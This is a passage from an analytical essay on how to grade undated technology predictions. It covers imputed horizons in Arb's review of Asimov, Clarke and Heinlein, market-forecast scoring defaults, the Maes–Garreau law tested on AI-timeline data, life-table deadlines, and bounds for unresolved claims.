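Asimov's rate rises from 48% to 83% in the second group, but that group excludes his predictions about economics and culture as well as those with imputed horizons. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that the imputed horizons lowered his score unfairly. Karnofsky's other counts show how much the rate can rise from the change of subject alone. Across all levels of difficulty, Asimov had 23 correct and 29 incorrect predictions (44%), compared with 11 correct and 4 incorrect (73%) on technology alone. Both of these counts include imputed dates, so the rise of 29 percentage points comes from the change of subject.

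The samples are also tiny. Heinlein's 0% rests on a single prediction, and Asimov's 83% on six. If one of Asimov's five correct predictions had been wrong, his success rate would have been 67%. A standard 95% confidence interval for his underlying success rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%, which includes 48%.

Pooling the authors doesn't solve the problem. Together they got 25 of 62 difficult predictions right (40%), compared with 11 of 18 in the stricter group (61%). But Heinlein, who has by far the worst record, made 17 of the 62 and only one of the 18. Without him the rates are 53% and 65%, so much of the gap comes from the mix of authors.

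To isolate the effect of imputation, a grader would have to keep the predictions fixed and change only their deadlines. One way is to take predictions with real dates, replace each date with the average of the others, and count how many verdicts change. Comparing Karnofsky's groups can't isolate this effect because they contain different predictions.

### Where the imputed year enters the results

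The imputed years may not have determined many of the verdicts. Karnofsky describes the scorers as judging whether a prediction "now appears" correct. In Arb's spreadsheet, the note beside the claim about distant surgery reads "Rare and dodgy" and links to a list of uses of remote surgery. The first operation across an ocean took place in 2001, so a grader using a 1997 deadline could have written that none had happened yet. The note looks more like a judgement of the technology in 2022. If the scorers often worked this way, they were in effect using the day they checked an undated claim as its deadline.

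The imputed year still affected which predictions Karnofsky counted. His tables include only predictions that look at least 30 years ahead, though he says very few have shorter horizons. Clarke's undated claims were all included because their imputed horizon was an average of 37 years. An average of 29 years would have excluded them all. The rule can also delay grading, since an undated claim Clarke made in 1990 would have an imputed year of 2027, too late to be graded in 2022.

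The spreadsheet also gives each prediction a score, and the imputed horizon enters that calculation directly. The figures in its rows follow this formula:

score = c × log₁₀(h) × (d/5) × (v/2)

Here c is 1 for technology alone, 0.66 for its economic effects and 0.33 for its cultural ones. The horizon in years is h, the difficulty is d, and the verdict v is 2 for correct, 1 for ambiguous and 0 for incorrect. The 3D-printing claim has c = 1, d = 3 and v = 2, so a horizon of 37 years gives it a score of 0.94. The score would be 0.78 with a horizon of 20 years and 1.07 with 60 years. A correct prediction therefore scores higher when the grader assumes a longer horizon, even if the speaker had expected the event within a decade, while an incorrect one scores zero at any horizon.

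### Testing the average

The averaging rule treats undated predictions as if their authors had left out the dates at random. That would be reasonable if Clarke had forgotten to mention a year, but people often omit a date because of what it would have been. Someone who expects a machine in ten years may say so, while someone who thinks it is centuries away may write "one day". Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". No average of the dated predictions can correct for this, because the missing dates differ from the ones the grader can see.

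Clarke's phrasing suggests that he had a distant date in mind, or none, for long-distance surgery and atom-building machines. If so, 37 years is too short and makes him look wrong too early. A speaker may also leave out the date because the event seems so close that nobody would ask, as with Clarke's remark about 8mm video. An average horizon would be far too long for that claim.

The average also depends on which predictions the grader counts as dated. The spreadsheet lists the claims from *July 20, 2019* with a horizon of 33 years and a target year based on the anniversary of a Moon landing. If Clarke's average includes these claims, they affected the deadline assigned to what he wrote about surgery in 1960.

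A few long horizons can distort the mean even when the dates are missing at random. Suppose the computer scientist of 1970 had made five dated predictions, with horizons of 10, 15, 20, 25 and, for a city on Mars, 130 years. The mean is 40 years, which gives the undated claim about translating novels a deadline at the end of 2010. The median is 20 years, which gives 1990. If the machines had passed the test in 1999, the claim would be right by the mean and wrong by the median. Four of the five horizons were 25 years or shorter, so the median describes the speaker's habits better.

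The median still gives one date, and one date hides how uncertain it is. A grader can show the uncertainty by using each of the speaker's five horizons in turn:

| Horizon | Deadline | Verdict if the event happened in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | End of 1980 | Wrong |
| 15 years | End of 1985 | Wrong |
| 20 years | End of 1990 | Wrong |
| 25 years | End of 1995 | Wrong |
| 130 years | End of 2100 | Right |

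The claim is right under only one of the five deadlines. It was scored as right under the mean deadline because that one long horizon raised the mean. Trying several deadlines is an example of what statisticians call multiple imputation, in which they fill each gap several times with plausible values, repeat the analysis for each, and report how much the results vary.

Using several imputed values doesn't solve the problem of dates that are missing for a reason, but it makes the effect on the result easy to test. If the grader suspects that the speaker's undated claims cover twice as long a period as the dated ones, the grader can double all five horizons. The deadlines become 1990, 2000, 2010, 2020 and 2230, and the claim is now right under four of the five. The dated predictions can't show whether doubling is correct, so the honest course is to publish both results.

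The choice of horizon matters even more for a set of claims, because one wrong horizon biases every verdict in the same direction. For example, of ten undated predictions made in the same year, nine might come true after 5, 12, 18, 22, 26, 31, 34, 39 and 48 years, and the tenth never. Three of the ten count as correct with a 20-year horizon, and eight with a 40-year horizon. A larger sample would make the success rate look more precise without reducing this error.

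### Other people's predictions

If the speaker made few or no dated predictions, a grader can borrow a horizon from other people who predicted the same event. For human-level AI, the grader could use the MIRI dataset, in which the predicted date is often 16 to 25 years after the forecast. A borrowed horizon has the advantage of concerning the right subject, which the speaker's own average may not. Clarke's typical horizon for rockets may be weak evidence of how soon he expected a thinking machine.

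Other people's dates show what those people believed, and a speaker who gave no date may have disagreed with them. Someone who answers a colleague's "within twenty years" with "it will come, one day" probably means to reject that deadline, and a grader who borrows it would be assigning it to them anyway.

Public statements about AI tend to give earlier dates than surveys do, so a horizon borrowed from public statements would be too short for a speaker with typical views. The grader should use only forecasts made at about the same time as the prediction, so that a claim from 1960 isn't given a horizon based on the views of people who had seen fifty more years of research.

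### Default windows in market forecasting

Graders of stock-market forecasts have had to handle thousands that lack a time horizon. For its *Guru Grades*, the investment research firm CXO Advisory collected 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 experts. It compared them with later returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and found 46.9% accurate.

When a forecast gave no horizon, the firm set one based on how often the expert published. It treated an undated forecast in a weekly column as covering the next week, and one in a monthly letter as covering the next month. The firm left out forecasts that were too vague to grade.

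The horizon also determines what counts as success. CXO Advisory treats a gain of about 0.1% in a week or 4% in six months as normal for the index, and a bullish forecast is right only if the index rises more than that. If an expert writes "be bullish" and the index is up 0.5% after one week and 1% after six months, the forecast was right over a week but wrong over six months.

Publishing frequency is a weak guide to what an expert meant. A weekly columnist may repeat one view about the coming year in fifty columns, and if the columnist leaves out the horizon, the rule turns a one-year forecast into a one-week forecast. The firm warns that consecutive forecasts are often not independent because experts publish at intervals shorter than their forecast horizons. The rule is unsuitable for technology predictions, since it would give a monthly magazine's article on fusion power a deadline of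 one month.

The firm also measured returns over fixed windows of 5, 21, 63 and 254 trading days after publication. Moving the starting date by one day makes no practical difference over 37 years, but one day is a fifth of the shortest window and can lead to a dispute. In 2009 the forecaster Jason Kelly complained to CXO Advisory that it had measured his call for a rally from the wrong day, because he had published in Japan. By his count the index had fallen 5.7% over the five days, not 9.9%, so his call failed either way. The firm replied that his article had appeared early on the same date in New York.

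Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, reworked the same data with a different default. They kept the firm's verdicts but gave each forecast a weight for its time frame:

- A forecast for up to one month has a weight of 0.25.
- A forecast for up to three months has a weight of 0.50.
- A forecast for up to nine months has a weight of 0.75.
- A forecast for more than nine months has a weight of 1.00.
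- A forecast with no time frame has a weight of 0.25, unless something else in it suggests a longer one.

They multiplied this by a second weight, 1.0 for a specific forecast and 0.5 for a less specific one. A forecaster's accuracy is the total weight of their correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all their forecasts. A program assigned the weights by searching for keywords, and treated "soon" as a sign of a very short time frame.

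An unstated horizon can greatly change a forecaster's accuracy in this scheme, though it can't change a verdict. A forecaster with two specific forecasts, a correct one with no time frame and a wrong one for the next year, has an accuracy of 0.25/(0.25 + 1.00), or 20%. If the undated forecast had also been about the next year, the accuracy would be 50%.

The effect could be large across the dataset, because 66% of the forecasts had a weight of 0.25. That group includes both forecasts for the next few weeks and forecasts with no time frame, so the percentage doesn't show how many horizons were missing. Bailey and colleagues note that most of the correct forecasts are also in this group and describe them as short-term, but some may have been long-term forecasts with no stated date.

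Only 37% of the forecasters were more accurate under the new weights. John Buckingham rose from eleventh place to first, on just 17 forecasts, because his correct ones mainly covered longer periods. LeCompte reports in *Guru Re-grades* that the average forecaster moved 4.6 places. He also notes that the new study counts 6,627 forecasts while the original data has 6,582, with discrepancies for four forecasters. These changes don't isolate the effect of the default for missing horizons, because the weights for stated horizons and for specificity also affected the results.

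Arb gave an undated claim the average horizon, and so about average credit for looking ahead, while Bailey's group gave it the lowest weight available. The low weight is easier to defend as a discount for vagueness than as a guess about what the forecaster meant, because a forecaster who names no date takes less risk of being wrong. A grader of technology predictions could apply the same discount, but would still need a deadline to decide which claims were right. Bailey's group didn't need one only because CXO Advisory had already judged the forecasts.

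### Leaving the year to a language model

Language models can collect and grade old predictions with little effort, and they can also fill in missing years. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried this kind of grading on a newspaper article by Asimov, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. In a typical run, the automated method found ten of them and gave seven of those the same verdict as Arb. The trial did not test the accuracy of the dates.

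Spicer posted a prompt for extracting predictions about AI online as jonnyspicer. Its only instruction on dates is that, if the text gives no timeframe, the model should "use your best judgment to assign a reasonable resolution year". The model can therefore use any of the sources in this section, or none, and switch between them from one claim to the next.

The prompt also limits the output to the prediction and its year, and lists extra fields as an error, so nobody can tell from the output which years the speaker gave and which the model supplied. Arb's separate columns preserve most of that information.

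Hindsight can also affect the choice of horizon. If a model's training data includes the date when 3D printers appeared, that date may influence the "reasonable" year it assigns to Clarke's 1960 claim, and so bias the verdict. Human graders are also prone to hindsight, but they can set the horizon before they look up the outcome. Running the model several times would measure its inconsistency, not the speaker's uncertainty about the date. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to keep its output stable. It would be safer to tell the model to leave the year blank when the text gives none, so that the grader can fill every gap by one published rule.

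## The speaker's expected lifetime as a deadline

When a text gives no date and the speaker made no other forecasts, a grader can often still find out how old the speaker was. The grader can then set a deadline by adding the speaker's remaining life expectancy to the date of the claim. Claims that something will happen "in our lifetime" need a deadline of this kind. Some writers argue that people generally expect exciting technologies to arrive while they are still alive to enjoy them, an idea known as the Maes–Garreau law. If they are right, a grader could use the speaker's lifetime even for claims that never mention it, such as "machines will eventually translate novels".

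### The origin of the law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, presented the idea in June 1993 at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. The festival's programme, *Genetic Art • Artificial Life* (1993), lists her on a panel called "The Desire for Immortality". It quotes another speaker beside the panel's title, Larry Yaeger of Apple, who wanted to copy his consciousness onto a computer just before he died.

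The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for whom Maes had worked as a postdoctoral researcher, described her talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted the "downloading" of consciousness into silicon, now usually called mind uploading. She plotted the years they predicted against the years in which they would turn seventy, and Brooks wrote that the two matched for each person.

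The evidence for this match is one listener's summary, published about ten years later. Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), the founding account of the law, reports that Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. The catalogue of the festival, Ars Electronica, is consistent with this. Three of her fellow panellists contributed essays on living longer, while Maes's *Building Artificial Creatures* (1993) is about computer-generated animals. Nobody can now check how many people she included or how close the two years had to be to count as a match.

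The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while reporting for his book *Radical Evolution*. According to Kelly, Garreau extended it to other technologies, suggesting that once people can imagine a technology as achievable, they tend to expect it within their own lifetime. Kelly combined the two observations and defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His law states that "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

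People often merge two of Kelly's claims under this name. The first, Kelly's law, is that most favourable predictions have dates before the speaker's expected death, whether by one year or by fifty. The second is that the dates given by Maes's colleagues clustered right before the years in which they could expect to die. A thirty-year-old who expects uploading within five years fits the first claim but not the second.

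A deadline is a latest date, so a grader needs only the lifetime claim to set one. If the clustering claim is also true, the deadline will be close to the date the speaker had in mind.

### How many predictions fall within a lifetime

Kelly tested the lifetime claim with help from a researcher. They gathered all the predictions they could find of the Singularity, which he describes as the arrival of the first superhuman AI, after which events become impossible to imagine. Half of the predicted dates fell before the speaker's death, assuming everyone lives to 100.

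A lifespan of 100 years is a generous assumption, and even if half of a generation lived that long, that would not be most of it. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025) describes a study that used six forecasting methods and found that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 is likely to reach an average age of 100.

In 2012 Kaj Sotala ran a similar test on the MIRI dataset. He could use 65 predictions, either because he knew the speaker's age or because the predicted date was so late that the speaker would obviously be dead. He assumed that everyone lives to 80. Of the 65 predictions, 31 (48%) placed AI's arrival before the speaker's death. Some people had made several predictions, so he also counted only each person's earliest, which gave 19 of 46 (41%).

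Both shares are below one half, but the sample is small. If the 46 people were a random sample of forecasters, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 56%, so the true share could be slightly more than half.

The assumed lifespan affects the result more than the choice between 65 and 46 predictions. Sotala listed, for 37 people, the gap in years between expected death at 80 and the predicted arrival of AI. Shifting every gap by ten or twenty years approximates his result for other lifespans. The shift is slightly wrong for any speaker already older than the assumed age.

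| Assumed age at death | AI arrives within the lifetime | AI arrives within five years of death, before or after |
|---|---|---|
| 70, as in Maes's talk | 11 of 37 (30%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| 80, as in Sotala's count | 18 of 37 (49%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| 90 | 23 of 37 (62%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |
| 100, as in Kelly's count | 27 of 37 (73%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |

Nine of the 46 people are missing from this list. They were probably the ones whose ages Sotala didn't know but whose predicted dates were too late for age to matter. If so, all nine dates fall outside the speakers' expected lifetimes, and the share within them, assuming a lifespan of 80 years, drops to about 40%.

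The lifetime claim is therefore true of these predictions if people live to 100 and false if they live to 80. Kelly's own essay shows how easy it is to apply the lifespan assumption inconsistently. He assumes that baby boomers were born in about 1950 and will live about 80 years, which gives 2030, but he puts their Maes–Garreau point at 2040. He then remarks that forecasters expect the Singularity to arrive, world population to peak and China's economy to overtake that of the US in that same year.

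### Whether the dates cluster near death

Sotala's 37 gaps run from 41 years before the speaker's expected death to 184 years after it. They would be close to zero if people predicted that technologies would arrive around the end of their own lives, but only six (16%) lie within five years of expected death in either direction. The eleven years before that eleven-year window contain seven predictions, and the eleven years after it contain four.

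Kelly wrote that the predicted dates fell right before death, so a supporter of the law could choose a window that ends at death. Nine of the 37 predictions lie in the eleven years that end with the year of expected death, against three in the preceding eleven years and six in the following eleven. This is a small surplus in the direction the law predicts. But 28 of the 37 people chose dates outside this window, and anyone who tries several windows on so short a list will probably find one with a surplus.

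Armstrong and Sotala later reported a higher figure in their paper. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the speaker's lifespan, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the speaker's expected death. They don't explain the change from six of 37, but the most likely reason is that the paper includes repeated predictions by the same people. Sotala's 37 gaps came from a list with one prediction per person, and that list had only 46 entries, so a set of 55 must contain some repeats unless the two men had found more ages. If the paper added 18 repeats to the 37, six of the 18 fell near expected death.

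Repeated forecasts by one person can produce such a rise even without a general tendency. Ray Kurzweil has consistently predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He will turn 81 that year, so each time he repeats the forecast, a count that includes repeats gains another prediction within five years of an assumed death at 80. His date fits the law, but Armstrong and Sotala note that he derives his forecasts largely from the growth of computing power, so the fit doesn't show that his expected lifetime influenced the date.

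### What age should do to the horizon

Clustering near death makes a prediction that a grader can test without choosing a window. Let a be the speaker's age and H the horizon in years. If people aim at death at 80, then

H = 80 − a + error

and the horizon shrinks by one year for every year of age. The main alternative is that people of all ages tend to put AI about twenty years away:

H = 20 + error

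The table shows what each would look like without the errors.

| Age when speaking | Horizon if aiming at death at 80 | Horizon from a twenty-year habit | Where the habit puts AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 years | 20 years | 30 years before death |
| 40 | 40 years | 20 years | 20 years before death |
| 50 | 30 years | 20 years | 10 years before death |
| 60 | 20 years | 20 years | In the year of death |
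| 70 | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years after death |

The last column shows why counting predicted dates that fall near the speaker's expected death can mislead. Speakers aged 55 to 65 who habitually predict twenty years ahead will name a date within five years of death at 80, even if they never think about dying. If a group's ages were spread evenly from 30 to 70, 11 of the 41 possible ages, or 27%, would produce such a date. That is more than the 16% and 22% found in the MIRI dataset, so those shares could arise without anyone basing a prediction on their own lifespan.

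The same habit could explain Maes's result. Her test used age seventy, so colleagues aged about fifty would have matched it if they expected uploading in twenty years. It also explains why Sotala found that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes, since they are more likely to live another twenty years.

The correlation between age and horizon separates the two ideas better. Without errors, it would be −1 if people predicted AI for the year they expected to die, and there would be no relation if they habitually gave the same horizon at any age. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in its edited version of the MIRI dataset. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but age accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in horizons.

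This figure is less decisive than it looks, because large errors would hide a real relation. If aiming at death were the true rule, the expected correlation would be

r = −s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the speakers' ages and e that of the errors. Sotala's 37 gaps have a standard deviation of about 44 years. If ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, r comes to only −0.26. In a sample of 65, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.25, so −0.017 is at the edge of what the law allows. But a rule that misses by 44 years would be useless for setting deadlines, even if a larger sample showed that age has some effect.

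### The 16-to-25-year cluster

The MIRI dataset gives more support to a habitual horizon. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The misread spreadsheet column that Grace found makes the split between the two groups unreliable, but it doesn't affect the combined figure of 34 of 95 (36%).

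Armstrong and Sotala call the expert result weak evidence of a preference for this range. Almost two thirds of the predictions fall outside it, and twelve are for dates more than 75 years ahead. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern, so the preference, if it exists, is old.

According to a common explanation, a researcher who says AI is twenty years away gains credit for working on something important, but will have retired before anyone can show the forecast was wrong.

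Taken literally, the career explanation fits only older researchers. If researchers retire at 65, a twenty-year forecast comes due after retirement for anyone over 45, but a thirty-year-old who makes it will still be working, at 50, when it fails. Someone who wanted a forecast to come due just as they retired would choose a horizon of 65 minus their age. That horizon also shrinks by one year per year of age, so the near-zero correlation counts against both the career explanation and clustering at death. The career explanation works better if people need only enough time for others to forget the forecast, since that time would be about the same at any age.

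Predictors may also have had a less calculating reason to choose twenty years, which is a round number that sounds neither imminent nor remote. Armstrong's use of midpoints may have added to the cluster, since it can turn both "between ten and thirty years" and "within forty years" into twenty. AI Impacts found a median horizon of thirty years when it used its own minimum probable years instead of Armstrong's dates.

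AI Impacts also compared the horizon of each prediction with the year it was made. The correlation was 0.13, so later predictions tended to have very slightly longer horizons. If everyone had a fixed date in mind, such as 2030, horizons would shrink by a year with each passing year. The result fits a habit of predicting about the same number of years ahead, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a shift would have been hard to see.

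### Technologies that could save the speaker

AI Impacts defends a narrower form of the law. The law is usually explained by people's wish to believe they will escape death. That wish should influence predictions about technologies that could save the speaker, such as mind uploading, more than predictions of human-level AI, which would not directly save anyone. The law could then hold for Maes's subjects but not in the MIRI dataset.

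People can be tempted to believe that a technology will arrive within their lifetime. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science writer John Horgan, then 54, mentioned his grey hair, bad knee and worse memory, and admitted that he would "love to believe" the singularity was near. He was describing that temptation, not predicting when the singularity would arrive.

The line between uploading and AI is harder to draw than AI Impacts suggests. According to Kelly, Maes's colleagues thought that the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop uploading immediately. For people who believe this, AI would save lives almost as directly as uploading, so the wish to survive should lead them to predict earlier dates for both. This motive should be strong in the Singularity predictions Kelly collected, yet only half of them fell within a lifespan of 100 years.

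Individual uploading forecasts can support the part of the law that says predicted dates fall within the speaker's lifetime, but not the part that says they fall near its end. Live Science's *The Singularity Is Near* (2013) reports on a congress whose goal was mind uploading by 2045. Its president, Dmitry Itskov, was 32 and determined to live forever. He will be about 64 in 2045, well within his expected lifetime but 16 years short of 80.

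A proper test would collect dated predictions of uploading along with the speakers' birth years, and compare them with the same people's predictions about technologies that could not save them. If the dates come from wishful thinking, only those for uploading should vary with the speakers' ages. AI Impacts proposes a related test, checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Until someone runs such tests, the narrower law depends on data that Maes did not keep.

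### Age in newer forecasts

Surveys avoid the MIRI dataset's bias towards people who chose to speak in public. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years and a 50% chance that it would automate all human jobs within 120 years.

With a lifespan of 80 years, only people aged 35 or younger would live to see the end of a 45-year horizon. No respondent could expect to live another 120 years. The survey also found that Asian researchers expected both milestones much sooner than North Americans did. That difference can look like an age effect if one region's researchers are younger, so a test of the law has to compare people of different ages within the same region.

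There is little evidence on age from the years since 2023, although the horizons in public statements have clearly become shorter. The blogger jessicata collected AI predictions made in 2025 and found a significant cluster of people who expected very large effects by 2030. The collection is skewed towards specific, near-term claims, so it can't show how common short horizons are overall, but it does show that many prominent forecasters no longer use horizons of 16 to 25 years.

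Nearly any five-year forecast falls within the forecaster's lifetime, so short horizons make the lifetime claim true for an uninteresting reason. In this collection, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AGI during the current US presidential term, which ends when he is 43. That is within his lifetime but 37 years before death at 80. If everyone expected AI within five years, almost every prediction would fit Kelly's law, but only those of people over 70 would cluster near the predictor's expected death.

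One reader of the collection had the impression that older people, especially researchers, expect AI later. If predictions clustered near the speaker's expected death, older people should instead have the shortest horizons. The reader gave no ages, so this is only a suggestion to test.

### Calculating a lifetime deadline

If a prediction mentions the speaker's lifetime, its natural deadline is the speaker's expected year of death. Sotala's fixed age of 80 is too crude because it gives a 79-year-old only one more year, when someone that age can usually expect several. He also had to make an exception for speakers who were already past 80. A life table solves both problems by giving the expected remaining years of life at each age.

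A life table follows a group of people, usually 100,000 births, and records how many are still alive at each age. Write l(x) for the number alive at age x, and T(x) for the total number of years that they will go on to live. The remaining life expectancy at age x is then

e(x) = T(x) / l(x)

Suppose the computer scientist who made a prediction at the end of 1970 was then exactly forty. The next table uses invented figures in ten-year steps. The total years lived in each step are ten times the average of the numbers of people alive at its start and end.

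| Age | Number alive | Years lived before the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90,000 | 875,000 |
| 50 | 85,000 | 795,000 |
| 60 | 74,000 | 640,000 |
| 70 | 54,000 | 405,000 |
| 80 | 27,000 | 160,000 |
| 90 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 0 | |

The last column adds up to 2,900,000 years. Dividing by the 90,000 people alive at forty gives 32.2 years each, so the deadline falls in March 2003.

A common mistake is to use life expectancy at birth, which includes people who died in childhood, even though the computer scientist had already survived it. If the same 100,000 people had lived a total of 3,680,000 years before the age of forty, their life expectancy at birth would be 65.8 years. Subtracting forty would leave only 25.8 years and move the deadline to 1996. If machines had passed the translation test in 1999, this mistake would have caused a correct prediction to be judged wrong.

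The grader also has to choose between two kinds of life table. A period table applies a single year's death rates to every age, while a cohort table follows people born in the same year and includes expected changes in those rates. A cohort table is better for this purpose because the speaker will live through those changes, but it depends on forecasts for anyone still alive. The Max Planck Society reports that cohort life expectancy rose by about five and a half months per generation for earlier cohorts, but by only two and a half to three and a half months for those born from 1939 to 2000. Projecting the earlier pace forward would make deadlines too late.

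Some predicted technologies could change the life table. A person who says "we will cure ageing in my lifetime" would live longer if the prediction came true, and if the deadline moved with the cure, the grader could never mark the claim as failed. The grader should use a table that leaves out the effects of the predicted technology.

### When to use it

Whether "in my lifetime" was literally true depends on when the speaker died, which is partly luck. If the computer scientist had died in a road accident in 1975 and machines had passed the test in 1980, the words would have been false although the forecast was sound. A grader should therefore use life expectancy at the time of the prediction to measure forecasting skill, and the actual date of death to judge the sentence as spoken. The words can also be true when the event comes after the life-expectancy deadline. About 30% of the forty-year-olds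 in the table live to 80, so many speakers would see an event that arrived several years after a deadline of 2003.

The grader also has to decide whose age to use for "in our lifetime". If the computer scientist was speaking to twenty-year-old students, he or she was probably promising that the students would see the machines, so their age should set the deadline. If the speaker's own age gives a different verdict, the grader should report both verdicts.

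"Eventually" and "one day" don't refer to a lifetime, so using a lifetime deadline for those claims requires evidence that people mean it anyway. The MIRI dataset provides little such evidence. Assuming a lifespan of 80, more than half of the people who gave dates put AI after their own deaths, and people who say "eventually" may be looking even further ahead. Kelly's law is also limited to favourable predictions, so a grader would have no rule for a claim that machines will eventually put translators out of work.

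A lifetime default would also treat identical claims differently. Suppose a seventy-year-old colleague had said "machines will eventually translate novels" on the same day as the forty-year-old. By the same life table, the colleague could expect to live another 10.9 years, which puts the deadline in late 1981. If machines had passed the test in 1999, the younger speaker would be right and the older one wrong. The correlation between age and horizon is −0.017, which gives no reason to think that older people mean shorter periods by the same words, as they would have to for the earlier deadline to make sense. A grader who used the rule would therefore mainly be giving older speakers worse marks.

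A speaker's expected lifetime can't set the deadline for a claim made by an organisation, because no actuarial table gives an organisation's life expectancy. The predictions that jessicata collected include such claims, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group Epoch AI. A grader could use the age of whoever signed the document, but the deadline would then depend on which employee signed it.

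## Leaving a claim unresolved

A grader who finds no good basis for a deadline in the wording, the context or the speaker's age can decline to set one. Graders do this in three ways, which are easy to confuse because none of them ever marks an "eventually" claim wrong:

- **Exclusion.** The grader removes all undated claims from the sample, including those that have come true.
- **Unresolved.** The grader keeps every undated claim in the sample, marks it right if the event has happened and unresolved if it hasn't, and reports how many are still open.
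- **One-sided confirmation.** The grader counts an undated claim as right once the event happens, and leaves it out of the count until then.

A grader who uses "unresolved" and one who uses one-sided confirmation give each claim the same verdict, but they calculate success rates differently because one-sided confirmation leaves open claims out of the total.

### One hundred claims

Suppose a forecaster made 100 claims. Forty had dates that have now passed, and 16 of them were right and 24 wrong. The other 60 said something would "eventually" happen, and 15 of those events have happened so far. The table adds a fourth treatment, in which the grader declares every unfulfilled claim expired.

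| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Not judged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 16 | 24 | 60 | 16/40 = 40% |
| One-sided confirmation | 31 | 24 | 45 | 31/55 = 56% |
| Unfulfilled claims expire | 31 | 69 | 0 | 31/100 = 31% |
| Unresolved | 31 | 24 | 45 | Between 31% and 76% |

One-sided confirmation gives the highest single figure because an "eventually" claim can leave the unresolved pile only by coming true. Let r and w be the numbers of dated claims that were right and wrong, and k the number of undated claims that have come true. The rate is then

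(r + k) / (r + w + k)

Each new success adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises any fraction below 1, and k can never fall. The forecaster's rate starts at 40%, reaches 56% after 15 successes and would reach 66% after 30. A forecaster who never gives dates has a rate of 100% from the first success onwards, however many other claims remain unfulfilled.

Exclusion avoids this bias, but the 40% then describes only the dated claims. The undated ones may be harder or easier to get right, and excluding them discards the evidence that could show which. Exclusion also works only if the grader applies it before looking at the outcomes. A grader who already knows them may be tempted to exclude a vague claim that came to nothing and keep an equally vague one that seems to have come true, which would reintroduce one-sided confirmation.

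If evaluators declare unfulfilled claims expired, the evaluation date becomes the deadline for all of them. By 2026, a claim from 1960 has had 66 years to come true and a claim from 2020 only six, so a forecaster would seem to get worse over time even with no change in skill.

### Reporting bounds

With 31 claims right, 24 wrong and 45 open, the forecaster's eventual success rate could range from 31% (if none of the 45 open predictions ever comes true) to 76% (if all of them do). A grader should report both figures along with the three counts, so that readers can make their own assumptions about the open claims.

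The range is as wide as the share of claims left open, here 45 percentage points, and a wide range can make it impossible to compare forecasters. Suppose a second forecaster made 90 dated claims, of which 54 were right, and ten undated claims, of which four have come true. This forecaster's bounds are 58% and 64%, inside the first forecaster's range, so the grader can't say who will be more accurate. Excluding the undated claims puts the second forecaster ahead, 60% to 40%, but only on dated claims.

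Waiting can raise the lower bound as more of the predicted events happen, but the upper bound stays at 76% because an "eventually" claim never becomes wrong. If only 20 of the 60 undated events ever happen, the range will narrow to between 36% and 76% and stay there.

A grader can narrow the range by adding an assumption. If the grader has good reason to think that at most 15 of the 45 open events will ever happen, the upper bound drops to 46%. The grader should state the assumption beside the result, since it removes 30 of the range's 45 percentage points.

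The bounds also depend on reading the undated claims as "eventually". If the original wording was "soon", some of the 15 successes may have come too late, and the lower bound could be as low as 16%.

### Exclusion in a review of futurists

The blogger Dan Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to learn which methods of prediction work. Luu scored Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler have no comparable percentages because Luu found most of their predictions too vague to score. Most predictions by Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill were too far in the future to score, with O'Neill writing mainly about 2081.

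The appendix to the review shows how Luu treated single claims:

- Luu left out any claim that something "may" happen, because it is true whether or not the event occurs.
- Luu left out some claims about trends that were already well under way.
- Luu left out claims with undefined terms and claims that would have needed more research or expertise to judge.
- Luu counted a near miss as a miss.
- When a claim joined several events with "and", Luu required all of them.

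Luu criticised Arb's grading of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because of the rule on "may". Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" both a passage saying that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest" and a string of questions about how computers might affect professional sports. Luu would have scored neither. Nobody would have marked the questions wrong if computers had not affected sports, so counting them as right is one-sided confirmation. Like a missing date, "may" or a question mark keeps a claim from being marked wrong.

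Luu's count for Kurzweil shows how exclusions can change a score. Luu scored 4 of 59 Kurzweil predictions as right, or 7%. Luu left out three other successful predictions but thought a reader could reasonably count them, which would raise the score to 7 of 62, or 11%.

Luu didn't exclude every claim that lacked a clear date. Some of Kurzweil's predictions were for the "early 2000s" or the "early 21st century", and Luu took these to mean well before 2010 because they came before the 2010 entries in Kurzweil's chronology.

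Dixon was harder to grade because his book *Futurewise* (1998) reads in places as if it covered the whole third millennium. Luu tried to keep only the predictions that seemed to be about 2022 or earlier, but admitted that Dixon's vagueness made some mistakes unavoidable. Luu graded two of the predictions "No, or not yet anyway".

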